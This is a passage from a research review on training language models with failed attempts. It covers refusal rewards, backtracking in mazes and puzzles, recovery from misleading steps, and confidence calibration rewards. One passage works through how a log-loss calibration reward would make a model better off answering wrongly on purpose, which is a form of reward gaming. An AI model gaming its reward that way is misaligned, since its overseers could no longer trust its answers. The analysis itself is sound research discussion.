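| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a rewritten refusal | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | +1.84 | +0.41 | −1.02 |
| 8 | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 12 | +0.75 | −0.50 | −1.75 |

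The most important case is the top row, where all 16 attempts fail and ordinary GRPO gives the model no training signal. CaRL adds 16 refusals with a higher reward than the failed attempts, so these problems give the model the clearest signal about when to refuse.

Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 Countdown puzzles, then tested it on new ones and on Sudoku, which this training did not include. The middle column gives the share of Countdown failures in which the model gave a wrong answer rather than refusing.

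| Training | Countdown solved | Countdown refused | Failures ending in a wrong answer | Sudoku solved | Sudoku refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 13.9% | 65.5% | 46.9% | 10.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.1% | 0.3% | 99% | 43.3% | 13.1% |
| New reward, no rewriting | 62.7% | 0.5% | 99% | 44.6% | 12.1% |
| Imitation of successes and refusals | 59.1% | 35.2% | 17% | 0% | 95.3% |
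| CaRL | 61.0% | 37.2% | 7% | 46.3% | 36.6% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model solve 4.4% more of the puzzles, but it also nearly eliminated refusals. As a result, the share of all puzzles with a wrong answer rose from 26% to 36%. CaRL cut that share to about 2% and solved slightly more puzzles than the original model. (The solved and refused columns imply that about 5% of CaRL's failures were wrong answers, not 7%. There are larger mismatches on Sudoku, but they don't change the order of the methods.)

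Guan and colleagues report that models never refused before training, yet Qwen3-8B's starting refusal rate in this comparison is 13.9%. They don't state which prompt they used for the comparison, but the most likely explanation is that the 0% comes from an ordinary prompt and the 13.9% from one that invites refusals. If so, ordinary reinforcement learning made the model stop refusing when invited to, rather than removing a habit of refusing without an invitation.

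The discrepancy also affects their explanation of why the new reward failed without the rewriting, which is that GRPO can't reinforce refusals if the model never produces any. That explanation fits a refusal rate of 0%. But if the rate was 13.9% and refusals were spread evenly across puzzles, about 91% of groups of 16 would include one. The larger Qwen3-14B started with fewer refusals (7.9%), yet the new reward alone cut its share of failures ending in wrong answers from 79% to 23%. Perhaps the smaller model's refusals clustered on a few puzzles, or a shortage of refusals wasn't the main obstacle. Even in the larger model, the new reward made almost no difference on Sudoku, where 79% of failures still ended in a wrong answer.

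For the imitation comparison, Guan and colleagues used rejection-sampling fine-tuning with refusals added: they discarded the wrong answers and fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions and valid refusals. This worked well on Countdown, but on Sudoku the model refused nearly everything and solved nothing. The 14-billion-parameter model failed in the same way. Both models seem to have learned to refuse unfamiliar puzzles, whatever their chances of solving them. But the learning rate for imitation was 80 times the rate for reinforcement learning, which may have caused some of the failure.

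CaRL mostly trains a model to report failure at the end of a search rather than to stop early. The rewritten attempts keep all the failed reasoning and change only the conclusion. On eight-number puzzles, the trained model still wrote 6,156 tokens on average, 13% fewer than the model trained with the new reward alone. Failure is also easy to recognise in Countdown, because a model can evaluate its best expression and compare the result with the target.

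The habit carried over only partly to problems without such a check. Judging from Guan and colleagues' reliability score, which gives half credit for refusals, the CaRL model refused about 31% of the AIME 2024 problems it failed to solve and 45% of the GPQA science questions. The original model refused almost none of either. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on AIME and 1.5 points on GPQA.

### Early mistakes and long traces

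Failed attempts also tend to be long. In the Countdown tests, Qwen3-32B wrote two to three times as much when it attempted a puzzle it couldn't solve as when it correctly refused one. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined where such attempts go wrong. They split mathematics traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into short segments and had Gemini 3 Pro mark every segment that introduced an error preventing the right answer. People checked the quality of the labels.

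More than 85% of the shifts from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of the traces contained only one invalid segment. After the mistake, the model typically kept writing steps that followed sensibly from one another but rested on the error, a pattern Zhu and colleagues call an epistemic spiral.

But they measured position as a share of the whole trace, so the longer the model continues after a mistake, the earlier the mistake looks. A mistake in the tenth segment is halfway through a trace of 20 segments but only a tenth of the way through a trace of 100. The result is therefore better evidence that the model continues long after a mistake than that mistakes happen early. It also comes from one small model trained by imitation.

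The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, rose sharply in the segment with the mistake. When Zhu and colleagues restarted failed traces from the last valid segment, at least one new continuation reached the right answer in more than 20% of cases. In those cases, going back would have been better than giving up. They didn't compare this with fresh attempts from the beginning, so it's unclear how much the valid opening helped.

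Zhu and colleagues used these findings to steer models as they reasoned. Their method tries short alternatives when entropy spikes, and near the end of the token budget it ends the reasoning if the model is about to write "Wait". It raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen on eight benchmarks from 51.3% to 59.8%. Without the rule for ending late reasoning, accuracy was 53.0%, so much of the improvement depended on making the model stop.

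### Warning signs that models don't act on

Well before a model makes a mistake, its activations and wording may contain useful evidence that it will fail. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied four open reasoning models on competition mathematics in *Stop Before You Fail*. A linear classifier used each model's activations at the end of the question to predict, with 97% to 99% accuracy, whether the model would solve it. In GPT-oss-20B, the balance between confident and uncertain phrases was also informative just 2% of the way through a reasoning trace.

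Yet the models abstained on none of the problems they failed, even when a system prompt encouraged it. This 0% may understate their tendency to abstain. Nearly all the failing attempts ran out of tokens at limits of 2,048 or 4,096, and if the abstention figure comes from those runs, the models had little opportunity to abstain.

The classifier's accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues mixed problems from contests of different difficulty, and a classifier could do well by recognising the harder contests. They acknowledge that the signal may partly reflect question difficulty. Expressions of doubt have the same limitation, since Nyandwi and colleagues found that these expressions barely separated good attempts from bad ones at the same problem.

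A sense of general difficulty may, however, be enough for deciding when to stop. When the classifier predicted failure, Zhang and colleagues made the response begin by admitting that the question was beyond the model. The models then abstained on 97% to 99% of the problems they would have failed, and overall accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points. The models' activations held enough information to decide sensibly on these problems, but the models didn't use it until an outside program forced them to.

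### Turning back at dead ends

Turning back is easiest to measure in a maze, where a program can find every point at which reversing is the only useful move. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained two models to solve mazes of up to 9 × 9 squares by writing out moves. They first trained each model to imitate 30,000 program-generated solutions, then trained it with RLVR on 12,000 mazes. At 2,500 dead ends, they measured the probability that the model gave to reversing its last move.

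| Model | Average probability after imitation | Average probability after RLVR | Dead ends with zero probability after imitation | Dead ends with zero probability after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 15.4% | 2,422 | 1,824 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 6.5% | 16.9% | 476 | 357 |

RLVR made backtracking from dead ends much more likely, but both models still usually failed to do it. Qwen3-8B's improvement was also uneven. After RLVR, its probability of backtracking was still zero at 73% of the dead ends but averaged about 57% at the rest.

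The program's solutions presumably lead straight to the exit, so a model that imitates them would never see a reversal. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) found a similar pattern in a block-stacking task, where training on correct solutions alone raised accuracy but produced hardly any backtracking. Under RLVR, a model can enter dead ends and earn a reward for getting out of them. However, RLVR also gives the model extra training, and it uses the model's own attempts instead of a program's. Saha and colleagues didn't test a model that imitated only its own successful attempts, so their results can't show how much the failed attempts contributed.

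RLVR also made the models explore less. Qwen3-8B solved 13.0% of mazes after RLVR, compared with 7.6% after imitation alone. But when Saha and colleagues prevented both versions from moving into walls, the imitation version solved 62.6% and the RLVR version only 39.2%. RLVR had taught the model to avoid illegal moves, while the imitation version tried a wider range of legal ones. In mathematics, the models also produced fewer distinct ideas after RLVR when continuing from the same partial solutions, about two fewer per 128 samples for Qwen3-8B and eight fewer for Gemma 3 12B. A model that turns back more often may gain less from doing so if it has fewer new routes to try.

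### Telling dead branches from live ones

More backtracking helps only if the model abandons branches that cannot succeed. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed Qwen3-8B's reasoning on logic grids, planning tasks and a four-number game similar to Countdown. A language model translated each step into a formal operation, and a program checked whether a correct solution was still reachable.

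On every task, the model's own checks caught fewer than a third of its invalid steps. In traces that ran out of space, a larger share of the tokens went to branches that could not succeed than in completed traces. The model also returned to branches it had already ruled out, and it had been right to rule out most of them.

The model also made the opposite mistake, rejecting branches that could still have led to a solution, and it seldom went back to them. Between a sixth and a third of failing traces contained a complete correct solution, but the model kept searching and usually ended with a wrong answer or no answer. The evidence that it abandoned good branches is weaker than the evidence that it missed errors, because human annotators confirmed 78% of the invalid steps the program flagged but only 32% of the premature switches.

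Frequent backtracking can be a sign of poor judgement. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) let models undo their moves in spatial puzzles. Weaker models backtracked often and improved, while several stronger ones rarely backtracked. Backtracking also doesn't fully undo a mistake. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that long failed branches biased later reasoning, and that deleting them before the model continued raised accuracy.

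### Recovering from misleading steps

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2026) tested whether models could recover when someone else's reasoning misled them. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning on a problem, added "Wait. Let me think" and the beginning of its reasoning on a different question, and let it continue. The main mathematics test used 200 problems that all 15 models had solved in all eight attempts, so a lack of mathematical ability can't explain the failures to recover.

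Across the 15 models, the average recovery rate was 74.9%. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average score on mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

Recovering from these misleading steps isn't quite the same as noticing a dead end. The steps had nothing to do with the original question, so a model could recover just by remembering what it was supposed to solve. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of AM-Thinking-32B's reasoning, which often restates the question, its recovery rate rose to 57.1%, so part of its weakness was evidently losing track of the question. A subtle error in a relevant argument would be harder to notice, and Qwen3-1.7B might do much worse at that.

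Li and Goyal fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on correct traces from three teacher models to find out which training choices affect recovery. Students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than students of QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, although their benchmark scores were similar. The absence of failures can't explain the difference, because all three sets contained only correct traces. Keeping only traces with correct answers evidently doesn't stop a student from learning its teacher's weaknesses.

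Li and Goyal then trained two of AM-Thinking-32B's students with GRPO, once further imitation had stopped helping. Recovery rose by 15 to 29 points, while benchmark accuracy rose by only 5 to 8, and the students caught up with the other teachers' students. Li and Goyal suggest that a model sees only successes during imitation, whereas reinforcement learning exposes it to failures and rewards it for recovering. This is the filtering hypothesis, but as in the maze experiment, switching methods also meant that the models learned from their own attempts.

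Released models show a similar gain. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered 61% of the time, while two models that other developers trained from it with reinforcement learning recovered 82% and 88%. But reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee good recovery, since AM-Thinking-32B was also trained with it and recovered poorly.

In a third experiment, Li and Goyal compared models trained on sets of 600 and about 800 carefully selected examples with models trained on sets of more than 8,000. The models trained on the small sets weren't always worse at recovering, but their recovery rates varied widely between checkpoints with similar benchmark scores. A developer who chose a checkpoint by its benchmark score could easily get one that recovers badly.

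### Why RLVR can improve backtracking but discourage stopping

RLVR can therefore make a model better at turning back but less likely to stop. Turning back sometimes leads to a right answer, so the usual reward reinforces it. The reward never favours stopping because, as with guessing, even a 1% chance of success earns more on average than giving up.

Separate studies tested the two effects, using mazes and mathematics for turning back and Countdown for stopping, and none measured both in the same model. Reinforcement learning also doesn't have to discourage stopping, since Qwen3-14B learned to refuse many of the Countdown puzzles it couldn't solve once a refusal scored better than a wrong answer.

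## What changes when failed attempts are kept in the training data?

A developer could test the effect of removing failed attempts directly by training two copies of a model on the same problems, one on every attempt and one on only the successes, and comparing how accurately each estimates its chance of solving a problem. Several teams have varied which attempts they kept, but most measured only how many problems the trained model solved.

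Keeping every attempt restores the teacher's pass rate to the data. A student that matched the unfiltered attempts perfectly would solve each problem as often as its teacher did, and its answers to a hard problem would usually vary enough between attempts to show that the problem was hard. But it would also learn to make its teacher's errors as often as the teacher made them. Developers therefore look for ways to train on failed attempts without teaching the model to repeat the errors.

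### A filter that halved expressions of doubt

One experiment measured how filtering training data affects expressed uncertainty. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher model 18,388 case reports with the correct diagnoses attached and had it write reasoning that led to each diagnosis. Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter student then learned to produce this reasoning from the case report alone. One copy trained on the unedited reasoning. The other trained on a version from which a program had deleted every phrase of the form "ground truth is X", which the teacher had written because it could see the answer. The researchers tested the teacher and both students on 2,000 new cases without showing them the diagnosis.

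| | Filtered student | Unfiltered student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.6% | 17.2% | 15.5% |
| Expressions of uncertainty per response | 2.12 | 4.53 | 4.09 |
| Self-corrections per response | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Confident assertions per response | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The filtered student expressed uncertainty about half as often as its teacher, although it was wrong four times out of five. The teacher had seen every diagnosis, so both students learned from traces written to support the right one, and the filter removed no failed attempts. Removing failures therefore can't explain the result, though it resembles what critics of success-only data would predict.

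The leaked diagnoses also affected how much the students hedged. In 34% of the test cases, the unfiltered student copied the phrase "ground truth is X" although it hadn't been given the diagnosis, and it named the wrong disease in 89% of those. Singh and colleagues suggest that the leaked labels produced extra counter-arguments in its reasoning, which would add both hedges and self-corrections. That can't explain the gap between the filtered student and the teacher, since the teacher wrote no such phrases during the test. But the deleted sentences may have contained hedges. Singh and colleagues' printed example begins with "I think", and a student that sees fewer sentences like this in training will probably write fewer of them, regardless of any change in its confidence.

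Another test was whether the models expressed more doubt when they were wrong. The filtered student corrected itself 1.34 times as often in wrong answers as in right ones, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.96 to 1.95, so the difference could be noise. The ratios for the unfiltered student (1.51) and the teacher (1.47) were clearly above 1. This doesn't show that filtering made the student's doubts less informative, because the three intervals overlap a great deal and the filtered student corrected itself only about once in every seven responses. It also made fewer confident assertions than its teacher, so its writing wasn't simply more confident. Each student was trained only once, so some of the differences may come from chance.

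### When wrong answers were worth imitating

Experiments in mathematics and programming suggest that imitating failed attempts can do quite little harm. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a 27-billion-parameter model, Gemma-2-27B, make 64 attempts at each training problem, then chose one attempt with a right answer and one with a wrong answer where both existed. They fine-tuned smaller models on one kind or the other, or on solutions written by people. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

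| Test | Human solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | – | 16% | 36% |

Training on wrong answers beat training on human solutions, even though the human solutions were all correct. But human solutions also differ in style from anything a model writes, and style affects the score. When Gemma-2-27B paraphrased the human solutions to MATH, the small model's score rose from 17% to 20%. It is fairer to compare model-written traces that have right answers with those that have wrong ones, and the right answers did better on three of the four tests. The exception was GSM8K, where each training set had only 594 examples. Each of these figures is the best test score a model reached during training, so they are probably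 somewhat too high.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, 2025) trained large student models on traces from smaller teachers already trained with reinforcement learning. Each teacher attempted each problem once, so the mixed set contains every attempt. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests and one science test.

| Student | Teacher | Before training | Wrong only | Mixed | Right only |
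|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.7% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 38.9% | 55.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% |

Training on wrong traces gave a large part of the benefit of training on right ones, though some of that benefit may have little to do with reasoning. Before training, the 7B student scored 14% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. It was probably failing to finish with an answer the grader could read, and traces that end in a clear answer would help with that even if the answers were wrong. The mixed sets were larger than the right-only sets but gave results 1 to 5 points worse, and the loss was greatest for the student with the weakest teacher.

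### When wrong answers did harm

Wrong answers were much more damaging in *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (Kabra, Jha and Reddy, 2025), a question-answering study. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a reasoning model's traces from answering SQuAD-v2 reading questions, then tested it on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. Some BBQ passages contain the answer. For those that don't, the right response is "Not in background". The table shows scores averaged across questions about age, religion and nationality.

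| Training traces | Passage contains the answer | Passage doesn't contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 15% |
| Wrong only | 16% | 13% |
| Mixed | 78% | 59% |
| Right only | 91% | 79% |

The last column measures abstention, which most of these comparisons don't. Training on successes alone raised it from 15% to 79%, whereas models trained only on solvable mathematics problems abstained less. The results differ because SQuAD-v2 includes unanswerable questions and the grader counted declining them as correct, so the filter removed unjustified answers and kept many justified refusals. Training only on successes therefore doesn't have to make a model overconfident if the training set includes unanswerable questions and the checker accepts refusals to answer them.

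The same feature may explain why training only on wrong responses was so harmful. A response to an unanswerable question is wrong when it gives an answer, while wrong responses to answerable questions are often refusals. A student model that imitated both would learn to answer unanswerable questions and refuse answerable ones, so it would do badly on both.

The length of the task also matters. A failed mathematics attempt can contain twenty sound steps and one slip, and imitation trains the student on every step. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B and judged that six had only minor problems. They judged four of ten right-answer traces to be fundamentally flawed, so the final answer was a rather poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. In a reading question, the reasoning is short and the answer comes straight from the passage, so a wrong attempt contains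 less worth copying.

Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, then trained Gemma-2-2B on mixtures of these and traces that reached the right answer. Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH fell from 23% with no flawed traces to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were. With a quarter flawed, the traces lost most of their advantage over human solutions as training data.

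Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, kept every final answer in the training data correct and corrupted only the reasoning. Models had to classify each question, find the relevant fact, and then answer. In the corrupted traces, both the classification and the fact were wrong. On questions about overlapping dates, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 64% right after training on corrupted traces and 53% after training on sound ones. On web search questions, it got 20% right with corrupted traces and 26% with sound ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly worse with corrupted traces even on the date questions (79% against 82%).

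A student model that reaches the right answer after citing the wrong fact has learned to answer without relying on its reasoning. That may not reduce its accuracy, but it could make the model worse at judging its answers. Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used the alternatives in its trace to set its confidence, and a model whose answers don't depend on its trace would lose that evidence. Bhambri and colleagues measured answers and steps, not confidence, so the effect on confidence is a guess.

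### Turning failures into recoveries

A model can learn what to do after a failed attempt rather than learning to imitate it. In an early example, *Stream of Search* (2024), Gandhi and colleagues wrote out whole searches for solutions to Countdown puzzles, including the branches that failed, and trained a small model from scratch on the text. Its accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only on the shortest correct solutions.

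*Search, Fail, Recover* makes the return from a dead end an explicit action. The training has four steps:

1. The model learns the format by imitating correct solutions.
2. It explores from points along those solutions, and a checker marks which branches remain valid and which fail.
3. For each failed branch, the software builds an example in which the right action is to return to the point where the branch began, with the checker's reason for the failure.
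4. The model trains on the valid continuations and the returns together, then explores again.

When the trained model backtracks during a test, the software removes the abandoned branch from its context and leaves a short note about what went wrong. These notes improved results on small Sudoku puzzles, probably because a model without a record of a failed branch can easily enter it again.

| Task | Successes only | With failed branches |
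|---|---|---|
| Hidden graphs | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| Block stacking | 29% | 50% |

The result on hidden graphs is the most dramatic but also the least surprising. The model has to find a path through a network while seeing only the exits from its current position. It can't tell which exit leads to the goal without trying exits and coming back from the wrong ones, so the correct paths in the training data teach it almost nothing about which way to go.

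Only some of the gains on the other tasks come from learning to backtrack. The model that trained on failed branches also explored and trained over several rounds. A fresh copy trained once on all the data from those rounds solved between 69% and 74% of the mixed Sudoku puzzles. The repeated training therefore accounted for much of the improvement from 65% to 82%. In block stacking, the new method solved nearly 700 tasks that success-only training didn't, but backtracking helped with just over 11% of them.

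In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics, where no checker can mark each step. They had R1-Distill-Qwen-7B make eight attempts at each of 3,000 problems, took the first half of each failed attempt, and had the model continue from there five times. They kept the continuations that reached the right answer. The training loss covered only the continuation, so the model was given the failed opening but wasn't trained to write it.

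With 6,000 examples each, recovery training raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 30.0% to 37.5%, while training on ordinary successes raised it to 34.7%. The 2.8-point gap is less than one problem on a 30-problem test, although each score averages 32 attempts per problem. Success-only training scored 35.3% with 8,000 examples but 30.0% with 10,000. Chen and colleagues interpret this drop as a collapse caused by imitating only successes, but it could also mean that scores vary by several points between training runs. Recovery training's higher scores on all seven benchmarks, in both this model and a 14-billion-parameter one, are better evidence.

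Even so, the two sets of examples also differ in how hard their problems are. Every recovery example comes from a problem that the model failed at least once, whereas ordinary successes come disproportionately from easy problems. Harder problems alone might explain some of the gain. A fairer baseline would use complete successes from the same problems in the same proportions.

Recovery data also bring back only part of what filtering removes. They restore dead ends, but every example still finishes with a right answer. Suppose a continuation from a failed opening succeeds with probability q. Out of five continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is

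1 − (1 − q)^5

This is 41% when q is 0.1 and about 5% when q is 0.01. Most failures on very hard problems therefore produce no example, and those problems again drop out of the data. The remaining training data contains many examples of recovering from a mistake but none where the right decision was to stop.

### When training on backtracking hurts

More training on failed attempts doesn't always improve a model. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, tripling the number of passes over failed branches made the model better at choosing where to backtrack to in Sudoku, but not at continuing from there, and usually lowered the share of puzzles it solved.

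*Search, Fail, Recover* also cites two earlier studies that found that the value of backtracking depends on the task and the training data. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared models that search and backtrack within one long trace with models that use the same amount of compute to write several short, direct solutions. The backtracking models did better on Sudoku but worse on Countdown. This is consistent with *Stream of Search*, which also used Countdown, because Gandhi and colleagues gave both of their models a single try, and a long search that beats one direct attempt may still lose to many. Qin and colleagues suggest that training on written-out searches can also make a model keep using an inefficient search method, and they found that subsequent reinforcement learning improved the backtracking models.

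In the other study, *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), Cai and colleagues varied the number of backtracking steps in the imitation data before reinforcement learning. Problems with larger search spaces tended to need more steps, so using the same number for every problem would give some too many and others too few.

### Reinforcement learning from a wrong start

Reinforcement learning already uses failures, but a model produces fewer of them as it improves. Kim and colleagues wanted more failures from the 2,147 MATH problems that their small model rarely failed. They took one failed attempt at each problem and cut it at the point from which the model would recover about half the time. Training then began from that point instead of from the question, so nearly every group of attempts contained both successes and failures.

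| Training | Average over five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 problems, from the question | 40.7% |
| The 2,147 problems, from a wrong start | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |

The third and fourth rows can be compared directly because they use the same problems, algorithm and number of attempts, and differ only in where the attempts begin. The last row suggests that the benefit comes largely from problems of the right difficulty, since new problems with a pass rate of about 50% worked almost as well. Choosing the cut carefully made little difference, since cutting every failed attempt in half gave 44.3%. But adding the MATH problems that the model failed more often reduced the average to 42.3%, so the method doesn't combine well with every source of data.

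Wrong starts had a separate effect on recovery. Kim and colleagues took 131 problems that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They gave each model the first 30% of one of its own attempts, either right or wrong.

| Model | No opening | Wrong opening | Right opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on new medium problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
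| Trained from wrong starts | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

The model trained from wrong starts lost much less from a bad opening. The model trained on medium problems didn't show this benefit, so higher accuracy can't explain it. But the model trained from wrong starts also gained less from a good opening, and the gap between right and wrong openings shrank from 32 points to about 19. It seems to have learned to rely less on any opening rather than just to detect errors better, since better error detection should have preserved the advantage of a good start. This makes sense because every opening in its training came from a failed attempt. Mixing in openings from successful attempts might teach it to tell the two apart, but Kim and colleagues didn't try this.

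### Masking the wrong steps

Some developers already mask poor steps in successful runs, which keeps those steps in the context but excludes them from the loss. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) applied this to failed runs. They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts at software tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4 label each step as good, unnecessary or harmful, without access to the attempt's outcome. It marked only about 7% of the steps in failed attempts as harmful, compared with 4% in successful ones. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

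| Training data | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in seven attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | – |
| Failures | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| Failures, harmful steps masked | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Successes | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Both | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Both, harmful steps masked in failures | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Both, harmful steps masked in all attempts | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Discarding the failures raised the score by 2.4 points over training on everything, and masking their harmful steps raised it by 3.7. Masking beat the usual success filter by 1.3 points, with twice as many attempts in the training data. That margin is small, since two training runs with different random seeds differed by about 1.1 points on average. Masking also didn't increase the share of issues the model solved at least once in seven attempts. It seems to have made the model more reliable on issues it could already solve.

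The model trained only on failures (second row) went from 7% to 28.5%, close to the 30.9% from training on successes. Most of what the model needed to learn was evidently how to work as an agent by opening files, running tests and editing code, and failed attempts demonstrate these skills nearly as well as successful ones.

Masking depends on identifying the harmful steps, and Claude's labels were poor. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, Claude found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it called harmful weren't. These errors may be why the results got worse when steps in successful attempts were masked too. In a successful attempt, a step that looks like a detour may be how the agent discovered the problem. Slinko and colleagues measured only how many issues the student solved, so their results don't show whether a student that sees its teacher's mistakes becomes better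 at predicting its own.

### Learning only from penalised failures

A more radical approach is to train only on failed attempts. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models on mathematics problems using two versions of reinforcement learning. One version only raised the probability of correct attempts, and the other only lowered the probability of incorrect ones.

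Penalising failures alone improved on the original model whether it got one attempt at a problem or as many as 256, and often matched PPO and GRPO, which use both successes and failures. Rewarding successes alone improved accuracy on a single attempt, but with many attempts the model solved fewer problems than before training, because its answers had become less varied. This is the closest of these experiments to a test of success-only data within reinforcement learning, because both versions learned from the model's own attempts but differed in which attempts counted.

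A single update shows why training on successes and training on failures have such different effects. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens, A, B and C, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If it picks A and succeeds, a reward of 1 changes the scores behind those probabilities by +0.5 for A, −0.3 for B and −0.2 for C, each multiplied by the learning rate. B becomes less likely even if it would also have led to a right answer. If the model instead picks C and fails, a penalty of 1 changes the scores by +0.5 for A, +0.3 for B and −0.8 for C. The penalty moves probability from the failed choice to the alternatives that were already likely, so several options remain likely. This only works if the model already has good alternatives, because a penalty can't supply a solution that the model would never write.

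A fixed penalty also uses groups in which every attempt failed, which GRPO ignores. It lowers the probability of each of those attempts, which pushes the model toward different ones. If a problem is beyond the model's capability, though, there may be nothing better to try, and the penalty applies to whatever it writes.

The greater variety could help calibration where confidence comes from agreement among samples, because a model that has narrowed to one approach can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. But variety alone doesn't teach a model to report that it will probably fail. For that, the failures have to provide a different training target, such as the refusals that Guan and colleagues wrote into failed Countdown attempts, or a confidence estimate that the model learns separately from its solutions.

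## Can confidence be trained directly, and at what cost?

Failed attempts can teach a model about its limits if training scores its confidence as well as its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write a confidence figure after each answer and changed the reward to

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared gap is the Brier score of a single answer. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence costs the model 0.81, and one given with 10% confidence costs it 0.01. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

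### Why an honest figure earns the most

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence q. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. The rewards for an answer with a 30% chance of being right are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
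|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

If the model honestly states its chance p of being right, its average reward is p², which rises with p. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, so the model still maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

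Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. If the penalty were the log loss, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The model would do better to be wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty is bounded.

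RLCR doesn't teach a model to decline questions, because a checker still marks "I don't know" as wrong, and a guess given with honestly low confidence earns slightly more on average. But RLCR can get a signal from groups in which every attempt fails, while ordinary GRPO gets none. If one failed attempt came with 90% confidence and another with 20%, their rewards are −0.81 and −0.04, so training favours the lower estimate.

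### Results inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. They left out the division by the standard deviation, which had exaggerated forecasts in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. One set of runs used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts in two paragraphs. They deleted both paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model often had too little information. The other runs used 15,000 mathematics problems. The "elsewhere" columns average the results of six other tests for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

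| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None (HotpotQA tests) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| – | None (mathematics tests) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
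| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
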